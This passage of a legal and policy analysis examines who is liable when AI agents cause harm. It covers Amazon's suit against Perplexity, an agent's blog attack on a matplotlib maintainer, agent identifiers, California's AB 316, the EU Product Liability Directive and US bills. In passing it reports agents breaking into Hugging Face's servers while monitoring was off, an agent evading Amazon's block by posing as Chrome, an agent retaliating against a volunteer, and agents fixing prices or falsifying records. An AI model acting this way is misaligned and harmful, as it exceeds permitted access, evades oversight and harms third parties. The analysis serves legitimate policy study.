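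A more basic dispute is whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the way companies test their models. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web wrote that some lawyers think such testing is exempt. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market, and OpenAI never meant to market the experimental model in the Hugging Face breach.

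The Commission could reasonably reply that a version of a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in that breach. It could also point out that the Act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which could describe an agent at work on another company's servers. The companies could answer that this phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that an escape is not planned.

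If the companies are right, the law is weakest when a developer has switched off an agent's safeguards to see what it can do. The victim's server is just as compromised when the intrusion is part of an experiment. European legislators could keep ordinary laboratory work exempt but end the exemption as soon as an agent enters a computer that its developer has no permission to use.

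## Civil suits: Amazon against Perplexity, and an agent whose owner was unknown

A victim who doesn't want to wait for a regulator can sue. Amazon was very well placed to do so when it sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November 2025. It knew who had built the agent it objected to, had tracked the agent for months, and could afford lawyers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a free software library, had almost none of these advantages in February 2026, when an AI agent whose owner was unknown published an attack on him.

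### An agent in the Amazon store

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

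Amazon's terms allow AI agents only into the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). They can do this with a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to give its name and version. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

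By Amazon's account, the dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had a deal. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in the store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string to get past the block.

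Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law, seeking damages and an injunction. In its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon compares Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick".

Customers asked Perplexity's agent to buy ordinary goods, and it did as instructed. Amazon alleged that Perplexity did wrong by sending the agent into customers' accounts after Amazon had told it not to. Amazon had warned Perplexity's chief executive directly, which made intent much easier to argue than in the Hugging Face breach.

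### Who was visiting Amazon

Perplexity's public defence was that people may choose who shops for them. In a company post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". In court, it argued that no Perplexity computer had ever connected to Amazon's, because the user's own browser fetched the pages and Perplexity saw only screenshots. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without anyone accusing Apple of accessing the store's website. It also argued that any intent the agent had was the user's.

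Amazon replied that Comet's agent, unlike Safari, decides what to click on next, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that sent messages through Facebook with users' permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the company liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

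Judge Maxine Chesney agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent far more on the problem than the $5,000 minimum loss required for such a suit. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of password-protected accounts and to delete the customer data it had collected.

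The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August, a three-judge panel threw it out.

The panel began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the agent is a tool, so the court had to decide who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. The judges decided that the customer had. They added that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime.

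This reasoning seems right when a shopper asks an agent for batteries and it buys them. It also confirms that someone who orders an agent to hack a computer can't blame the software. But it would be awkward to apply to an agent that breaks into a computer its user never mentioned. The user did not intend the break-in, and the developer might argue that it had only sent instructions. The panel didn't have to decide such a case. It left open whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to be treated as the one accessing the computer, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under tort law.

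The case also shows that it can be hard to say what a law-following agent should do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could act on how it predicts a court would rule. In March 2026, a well-informed agent might have predicted that entering a customer's Amazon account was illegal, and a federal judge would have agreed. By August, the better prediction was that entering the account did not violate the hacking laws. A regulator who had banned Comet in the spring for failing to follow the law would have banned a product that the appeals court thought probably lawful. A ban limited to agents that commit clear and serious crimes would mostly avoid this problem.

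### Back to the lower court

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of agents, according to MLex (2026). That is partly true, since a site's owner sees every visit. But Amazon also sells AI shopping tools, so it has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*.

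Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's computers, because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it.

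A contract claim has its own difficulty because the customers are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted them too, perhaps when it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024, or that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break them. As the Ninth Circuit pointed out, Amazon could instead enforce the terms against the customers, but few shops want to punish people for buying from them.

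More than ten months after Amazon sued, no court had ordered Perplexity to pay it anything or kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon's store for even a day.

### What an injunction adds

A company that owes only damages can continue a violation if it earns more from it than it pays. Suppose Amazon can prove that Comet's visits cost it $300,000 a year in staff time, and Perplexity earns $2 million a year from them. Perplexity would rather pay than stop. Under an injunction, it would have to stay out or negotiate, and Amazon could refuse or ask for anything up to $2 million a year. A judge can hold a defendant that disobeys an injunction in contempt of court and keep raising the fines until it complies.

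*Power Ventures* illustrates the difference. Facebook sued in 2008, and in 2017 it won about $80,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The damages can't have covered Facebook's legal fees, so it had fought for the injunction.

An injunction is also useful when nobody can measure the loss, or when the defendant has no money. It can require things that damages can't, such as the deletion of customers' data. A preliminary injunction, the kind Amazon sought, can stop the conduct months or years before a trial, which matters when an agent acts thousands of times a day.

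Because such an order comes before the trial, a mistake can do a lot of harm. A judge must therefore consider four things:

- whether the claimant is likely to win;
- whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair;
- which side would be hurt more by the wrong decision;
- what the public interest requires.

Amazon failed on all four in the appeals court. As evidence of irreparable harm, it said that Comet's agent "may not select the best price" or delivery method, which the judges found too abstract. It also said that the agent created security risks, which they found only weakly supported. A hospital would have a much stronger argument for irreparable harm if an agent were copying its records.

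Judges can make the claimant post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity wanted Amazon to post one, but Chesney refused to require it, as Smith notes. If the Ninth Circuit hadn't paused her order, Perplexity would have been shut out for about four and a half months, probably with no way to recover its losses.

The other limit is that an injunction mainly binds the company named in it. An order against Perplexity would not have stopped Meta, whose new AI assistant, Muse, was shopping on Amazon by September 2026. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either, and that Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon therefore blocked Muse, and customers who sent it to the store saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". A large company can protect itself this way while the courts decide, but most other victims can't.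 A statute would at least apply to every developer at once.

### An attack by an agent

Matplotlib is a free library that programmers use to draw charts. It has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. Volunteers maintain it, and in early 2026 they were receiving large amounts of code written by AI.

In February an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It used the account "crabby-rathbun" on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and apparently ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the agent was responding to a task that the maintainers had labelled as a good first one for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the change because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software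 engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In the post, it called him a hypocrite, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. In a passage quoted in Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026), the agent wrote that its code "threatened him," and it went on to suggest that he feared for his own value.

The agent's user, whom Shambaugh calls its operator, later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator said the agent ran on a schedule with very little supervision and used models from several companies. The blogger Jonas adds that the operator denied ordering the attack and claimed only to have let the agent run after giving it a "soul", OpenClaw's name for a file describing an agent's personality.

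This may well be true, but somebody who had ordered the attack would have reason to say the same thing. Proving it would require the operator's instructions and logs. The agent used several companies' models, so each supplier may have had only part of the record.

### What a defamation claim would have needed

To win a defamation case in the United States, Shambaugh would have had to show that somebody published a false statement of fact about him, that they were at fault, and that it harmed him. Publication would have been easy to show because the post was public.

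The main obstacle to a defamation claim is that most of the quoted attack is opinion. Calling someone a hypocrite or a gatekeeper is an insult that readers can't check against any fact. Guesses about a person's motives usually count as opinion too if the writer says what they are based on, and Shambaugh had in fact rejected the code. The claim would be stronger if the post had made a specific false accusation, such as that he took bribes to reject contributions.

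A human who had written the same post would probably have had the same defence. A ban on agents that don't follow the law might not have helped Shambaugh, because it is mostly legal to publish an unfair and unpleasant opinion of a volunteer, and a law-following agent could have done it too. Developers can train agents not to publish such posts, and many people would want them to, but that standard of decency goes beyond the law.

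If the post did contain a false statement of fact, the next dispute would be about fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. Shambaugh could argue that it is careless to let an agent publish posts about real people that no human has read, and a jury might agree. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who had never seen the post could hardly have done either, so a politician in Shambaugh's position would probably lose unless the operator had ordered the attack.

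The one American precedent on false statements by an AI system favours the defendant. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. An agent that publishes its accusations on the open web, without a warning that they may be wrong, would be harder to defend.

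### Finding the operator

A victim can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to identify him. GitHub would have had an email address and connection records for the agent's account, and the companies that supplied the models probably had payment details. An operator who had paid for a model with his own credit card would be easy to find once a judge approved the request, so Jonas goes too far in calling this kind of attack "untraceable".

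Judges don't automatically agree to identify the operator, because American law protects anonymous speech. Many state courts first require the victim to notify the anonymous speaker, where possible, and to produce evidence for every part of the claim that can be proved without knowing the speaker's identity. A case built on insults would probably fail here, and the operator would stay anonymous. In some states the victim could also have to pay the other side's legal fees.

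Shambaugh couldn't simply have sued GitHub, because Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. An injunction might not have gotten the post removed either. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to let a lawyer force Yelp to take down reviews, even though she had won a defamation case against the woman accused of writing them. A site may still remove a post voluntarily.

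Professional communities have other ways to deal with such people, if they know who they are. *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, in the magazine Actuarial Review, describes a hypothetical in which AI agents write the magazine's articles or sit actuarial exams, and says their creators would "likely be summarily identified and disciplined". Discipline is easier among actuaries, who have names, employers and qualifications to lose, than on GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

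### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these two disputes, and they apply to the earlier breaches as well.

| Condition | Amazon | Shambaugh | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known defendant | Yes | No, the operator stayed anonymous | Yes, once OpenAI came forward | Only after 83 days |
| Provable causation | Yes | Only with the operator's records | Yes, from OpenAI's own account | Yes, from OpenAI's records |
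| A loss worth suing over | Yes | Hard to measure | Yes, but the law may not cover it | Apparently slight |
| Money to collect | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities of meeting each condition multiply, so being weak on several is much worse than being weak on one. Suppose an agent's false accusation costs a freelance designer $20,000 in lost work. She has a 50% chance of identifying the operator, a 50% chance of winning if she does, and a 60% chance of collecting the money if she wins, so she can expect to recover $3,000. In the United States she would usually have to pay her own lawyer, and $3,000 won't cover the cost of a trial. She won't sue, so the operator's chance of liability in the deterrence model is close to zero.

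Large companies sue to win favorable rulings. The staff time Amazon spent on Comet is trivial for a company of its size, but a ruling that it can exclude other companies' agents would be worth a great deal of money. Private lawsuits will therefore produce much case law about shopping agents that big retailers object to, but perhaps very little about agents that defame freelancers.

Even with all four conditions in its favour, Amazon hadn't won, because it was unclear whether the hacking laws forbade what Perplexity did. Legislators can fix such problems by changing what the law forbids, and they can make small losses worth suing over by setting a minimum award or making the loser pay the winner's fees. These changes don't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue.

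### Identifying agents

Amazon and Shambaugh lacked different information about the agents they dealt with. Amazon wanted to know which of its visitors were agents so it could decide whether to admit them. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, but he would have needed its owner's name to sue.

A user-agent string can help only with Amazon's problem, and it is not very reliable, because an agent's developer can write "Chrome" in it. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature using a publicly listed key. But a signature from Perplexity would show only that the visitor was a Perplexity agent, not who had sent it.

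Researchers have proposed identifiers that go further. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues suggest giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator would know whom to investigate after an incident. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the technology that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. A user would give the agent a digital token recording who authorised it and what it may do. If a shopping agent started sending threats, the token would show whose agent it was and that the user had authorised only shopping. It couldn't show what else the user had told the agent in private, so a court would still need the logs.

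One objection to agent IDs is privacy. If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, websites can combine their records and learn what its user buys, reads and asks doctors about. Hackers and governments would want access to a central register of names. Some people, such as employees who expose wrongdoing, have good reasons to publish anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a law requiring every agent that publishes to carry its owner's name would face a similar challenge.

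A compromise could work like car licence plates, which show other drivers only a number but let the authorities look up the owner when they have a reason to. An agent could show each website a different number, while its supplier kept a list linking those numbers to the customer. A judge could order the supplier to name the customer on the same terms that courts already apply to identifying anonymous writers. This would stop websites from tracking most users, though users would have to trust the supplier.

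Identifiers also affect competition, because once agents are labelled, a shop can turn away all of them except its own. Perplexity's complaint that Amazon threatens "user choice" has some merit, since Comet's user-agent string would have let Amazon identify exactly which customers to block. Legislators could require that courts be able to trace agents without making agents identify themselves to every shop, but shops would surely object, and some of their security concerns are real.

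The hardest problem is an agent with no identifier. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no supplier to issue one. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but they would then need to distinguish those agents from people, which Amazon said it couldn't do with Comet. They might end up asking visitors to prove that they are human, and people who had never used an agent would lose privacy.

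Criminals, such as the extortionist who used Claude Code, would steal identifiers or do without them. Identifiers would help much more in finding careless owners, who don't plan to hide because they don't expect their agents to break the law. MJ Rathbun's operator was one of these, if the story is true. A modest first step would be to require the companies that supply models and host agents to identify their paying customers and keep that information for a year or two. Victims could then find many of these owners through a court, and nobody else would have to show identification.

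## Laws and bills that change who is liable

A victim who has found the person behind an agent must still prove fault, causation and a loss that the law recognises. Hugging Face would have had trouble proving such a loss, even though OpenAI had published an account of its own mistakes. Legislators can change what a victim has to prove without forbidding any kind of agent. California did this with AB 316, and the European Union did it with a new directive on product liability. Members of the US Congress have drafted two bills with similar aims, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act.

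### The administration's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on the threat of lawsuits than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that creators who are liable for what they build will make it safe. Two of Shavell's four factors, knowledge of the risk and administrative costs, usually favour liability.

The other part of the case is competition with China. Roll Call reports that President Trump and most Republicans on the Senate subcommittee that discussed rogue agents in September wanted to hold back on regulation for that reason. Waiting for a regulator's approval delays even the developer of a harmless agent, whereas liability costs that developer very little.

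The White House obtained promises from AI executives instead of setting rules. On 29 September 2026, the executives signed a document that makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists controls and audits that companies should have. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it directly. A claimant could still use it in court to argue that a company that skipped an audit it had publicly promised did not take reasonable care.

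An executive order in June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to access data unlawfully, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. This helps against users who tell an agent to break into a system, but it does little about break-ins that nobody asked for, because an executive order can't create a crime.

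Critics reply that current law may not cover such agents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the department's guidance, under which a prosecutor must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An OpenAI engineer who didn't know that the agents had reached Hugging Face would not have known those facts.

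Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, was less willing to excuse the companies. In his view, only the first company whose agents carried out such a break-in could say it hadn't known they were capable of one. He is probably right that the companies can now foresee these break-ins, but foresight alone is not enough for liability under the CFAA.

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession. Bessent's principle goes further than existing law, so anyone who agrees with it has a reason to support at least some of the measures below.

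### California removes one defence

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, not in January 2027 as Mills states. It was therefore already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

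The argument that AB 316 rules out comes from the law of causation. A careless person sometimes escapes liability because another person's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. For instance, if a thief steals an unlocked car and runs somebody over, the owner often doesn't have to pay. A developer might argue that its agent, like the thief, acted independently.

Mills overstates the law by describing it as assigning liability to the company that deployed the agent. The law removes a defence, but a debtor who sued over threats from a collection agency's AI agent would still have to prove a duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

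The statute also allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault. The agency can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected this agent to threaten anyone. In practice the two arguments are similar, and a generous judge could accept much of the barred argument as evidence about foreseeability. The foreseeability defence should weaken over time, though. After the experiments in which agents formed cartels and falsified records to meet a target, a company will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen that an agent told to maximise collections would break the law.

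The agency may also blame the laboratory that trained the agent, and the laboratory may blame the agency for failing to supervise it. California generally lets a claimant collect her whole economic loss from any defendant who was at fault, so a rich laboratory might end up paying a bankrupt agency's share. This helps with the judgment-proof problem only if the claimant can prove that the laboratory was careless too. A company that merely resold the agent might argue that it had not developed, modified or used it, but most such companies add their own instructions, which would probably count as modifying it.

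AB 316 makes no difference when the owner ordered the threats, since he could hardly claim that the agent acted autonomously. It also doesn't help prosecutors, who must still prove the criminal intent that hacking laws require. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal and lost, even though no such statute applied. The law's main benefit may be to save claimants the expense of defeating a bad argument.

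### Europe treats software as a product

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive defines software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, whereas American courts have left that question open. Its preamble treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer.

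A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm this causes. This goes further than AB 316 because even a careful company is liable for harm it didn't expect, unless nobody could have discovered the defect.

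Proving a defect in an AI agent could still be very hard without the manufacturer's records. Under the directive, once a claimant has produced enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For an agent, this could include logs and safety test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The change matters more in much of Europe than it would in America, where claimants already have broad rights to see the other side's documents. However, the directive doesn't require anyone to keep logs, so a company may have deleted them before a court orders disclosure.

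The directive also tells courts to presume some of the facts that a claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use |
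| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and such defects typically cause such damage |
| Either of these, or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that they are likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one will probably matter most for AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages an elderly man's heating turns it off in January to meet a savings target, and he ends up in hospital with hypothermia. His family can't explain exactly why the agent did it, and perhaps the developer can't either. The family would only have to show that the agent was probably defective, and the developer would then have to prove that it wasn't.

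The presumption about safety rules also means that advance regulation can strengthen liability. If European law required agents to refuse certain illegal acts, and an agent without that safeguard injured somebody by committing one, the court would presume that the agent was defective.

### The losses that Europe leaves out

The directive's main weakness is that it covers a narrow range of harm. Only people, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they didn't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they didn't use professionally. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

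If an agent frightened a debtor in Lyon into paying €400 she didn't owe, she couldn't use the directive to get the money back, but she could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder caused by the threats. A family could recover the cost of restoring photographs that an agent deleted, but a shop could not do the same for its customer list.

Most of the violations in the experiments and incidents so far involved copyright, price-fixing, falsified records or intrusions into organisations' computers, and few of these would give anybody a claim under the directive. It is better suited to agents that control cars, medical devices or homes.

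Manufacturers also have a defence if they never placed the product on the market. They have another if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. AI developers will often want to use it, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the developer knew, so published research on agents that break rules would count against the developer.

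Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available counts as its manufacturer. A company that trained an open-weight model to stop refusing illegal orders and sold the resulting agent would therefore be liable as if it had built the agent itself, which is sensible. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so an amateur who modified a model in the same way and gave it away might not be liable.

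A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of loss. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed that the breach had caused the system's behavior. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Because the proposal built on each country's fault rules, it would have helped businesses and people with financial losses wherever national law already compensated them.

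The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Technology industry groups had argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. Victims not covered by the Product Liability Directive now depend on national law, which varies widely. For example, French law compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness fairly readily, while German law mostly does not.

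### Operators and developers under the AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA to extend criminal and civil liability to people who operate or develop AI agents.

Accounts of the operator's offence differ on what the operator must know. Mills describes it as knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. On that reading, an operator only has to know that he is running an agent, which is true of everyone who uses one. In 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause the damage, which hardly anyone would know unless they had ordered the hacking.

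The word "recklessly" is also hard to apply. If it describes the agent, a court will have to decide whether software can consciously disregard a risk, and which agents to consider when many take part. About 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, for example, out of more than 1,200 that used the message board, according to METR's investigation as reported by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Some of those agents thought they had permission.

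It would be better to apply the word "reckless" to the human. Roll Call's account of Hawley's plan does this by referring to users who are liable for reckless deployment. An operator would then be guilty if he ran an agent knowing there was a serious risk that it would break into somebody's computer. A company that had no idea its agent might do this would not be guilty. The collection agency's owner would at least have to think about the risk before he started the agent.

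The bill sets a different test for developers. They would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agent was capable of and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is an unusual standard for a crime, though federal law also makes it a crime to pollute a river negligently. By late 2026, anyone who builds a strong coding agent has reason to know that it can hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

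This test, like the "failure to prevent" offence Australia is considering, would make the developer's precautions central to the case. In a case over the Hugging Face breach, a central issue would be OpenAI's decision to run its tests without its own monitoring software.

The bill would also apply when a user ordered the crime. In the Claude Code extortion case, a jury would have to decide whether reasonable safeguards would have stopped the agent from writing ransom notes. It might well decide that they would have, and that prospect would give suppliers a reason, which they lack under present law, to improve their agents' refusals. For users, the bill would mainly confirm existing law.

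Developers would not know in advance what counts as reasonable. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, great uncertainty of this kind leads firms to take too little care. The prospect of prison might instead make developers take too much, for instance by refusing to sell agents to honest security testers. A list of minimum safeguards would help, but writing one is a step towards regulation in advance.

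Murphy wants executives punished, possibly with prison, which would also reach managers who leave before their company pays. According to 葉, the bill would let both the US attorney general and state attorneys general act against operators and developers. The states would presumably bring civil suits, since they don't normally prosecute federal crimes.

Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help, because laws like it are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by making it an offence to recklessly let any automated system one controls break into a computer. A greater limitation is that the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that threatened debtors, fixed prices or falsified medical records.

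### Liability after reasonable care

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

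This applies Bessent's principle most literally. A victim would not need to find out what safeguards the developer had used or persuade a jury that others were available. The developer would also have to pay for harm that happened despite its care.

Hugging Face and the debtor are third parties who never agreed to deal with the developer's agent, so they had no chance to read its warnings, negotiate a price or choose a safer agent. That is a good reason to treat them more generously than a customer who bought the agent knowing its faults.

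The case for strict liability is weaker when a user orders the crime. If developers had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, Anthropic would have owed damages to at least 17 organisations that a user extorted by lying to its product. In theory it could recover the money from the extortionist, but only if it could find him. Carmakers aren't liable when bank robbers use their cars to escape. An AI developer has more control than a carmaker, since it can monitor its agents and cut a customer off. That supports holding the developer liable when it fails to do so, but a negligence rule is enough for that.

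Trahan could limit strict liability to harm that the user didn't intend. Developers would then have a reason to claim that a vague instruction was an order to cause the harm, and courts would have to read the logs to check. She would also need to decide which losses count, because a law that kept the usual bar on recovering purely financial loss would not help Hugging Face.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, is more cautious. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) points out, make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. That rule would be a useful addition to the CLAIM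 Act because it would shift liability to a company that had removed an agent's safeguards.

### The Hugging Face breach under the four texts

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so no other company shares the blame for running them. The results differ mainly because the four texts require different kinds of fault and cover different losses.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What someone would have to prove | Result for the Hugging Face breach |
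|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Carelessness, causation and a recoverable loss | OpenAI can't blame the agents' autonomy, but the loss may still not count |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 | A defect that harmed a private individual | No claim |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | A bill, not law | For a developer, inadequate safeguards and reason to know of the danger | Strong case against OpenAI as developer; as operator, it depends on the wording |
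| CLAIM Act | A draft | That the developer's agent caused a covered harm | Liable, if the draft covers the cost of responding to an attack |

The European directive gives no right to compensation for this breach, for four independent reasons: the breach came too early, the experimental model was never on the market, the victim was a company, and its losses were professional. If an agent on sale in 2027 broke into a photo storage service in Spain and deleted a family's pictures, the family could claim from the developer, but the storage service could not.

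The two American drafts do much better in the table, but they could apply only to a later breach of the same kind. The Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing past conduct, and courts presume that a new civil liability doesn't apply to earlier conduct. Reports disagree on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

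AB 316 is therefore the only one of the four that could affect a lawsuit by Hugging Face. It would help the company on causation, where the evidence was already good, but not with its difficulty over losses. Ohm's proposed right to sue under the CFAA would do more for victims like Hugging Face, if it covered companies.

### What easier proof does to incentives

In the deterrence example, a company's agent had a 1% chance each year of frightening people into paying $10 million they didn't owe, and a $40,000 precaution cut that chance to 0.2%. Suppose victims have an 80% chance of tracing the agent's messages to the company. If they succeed, they have a 40% chance of proving that the company was careless, or 60% if a court makes it disclose its logs. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness.

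| Rule | Chance of liability | Saving from care with $10 million in assets | Saving from care with $4 million in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 32% | $32,000 | $12,800 |
| Negligence with disclosure | 48% | $48,000 | $19,200 |
| Strict liability | 80% | $64,000 | $25,600 |

The precaution costs $40,000, so the company with $10 million takes it under either of the stronger rules but not under ordinary negligence. Disclosure alone is enough to get this company to take the precaution, and it doesn't make a careful company pay for harm it couldn't reasonably have prevented. AB 316 would change these figures only if courts would otherwise have accepted the defence it removes.

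The company with $4 million never takes the precaution, even if proof is easier, because it can't pay more than it has. Neither AB 316 nor the European directive requires companies to carry insurance. The directive does let countries set up schemes to compensate victims when the manufacturer is insolvent, which would help the victims but give a small company no more reason to supervise its agent.

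The 80% chance of tracing the messages may also be too high. If an agent conceals its activity and victims trace it only 20% of the time, the richer company saves only $16,000 even under strict liability. Rules about proof therefore work best alongside duties to report incidents and identify customers.

### Objections to more liability

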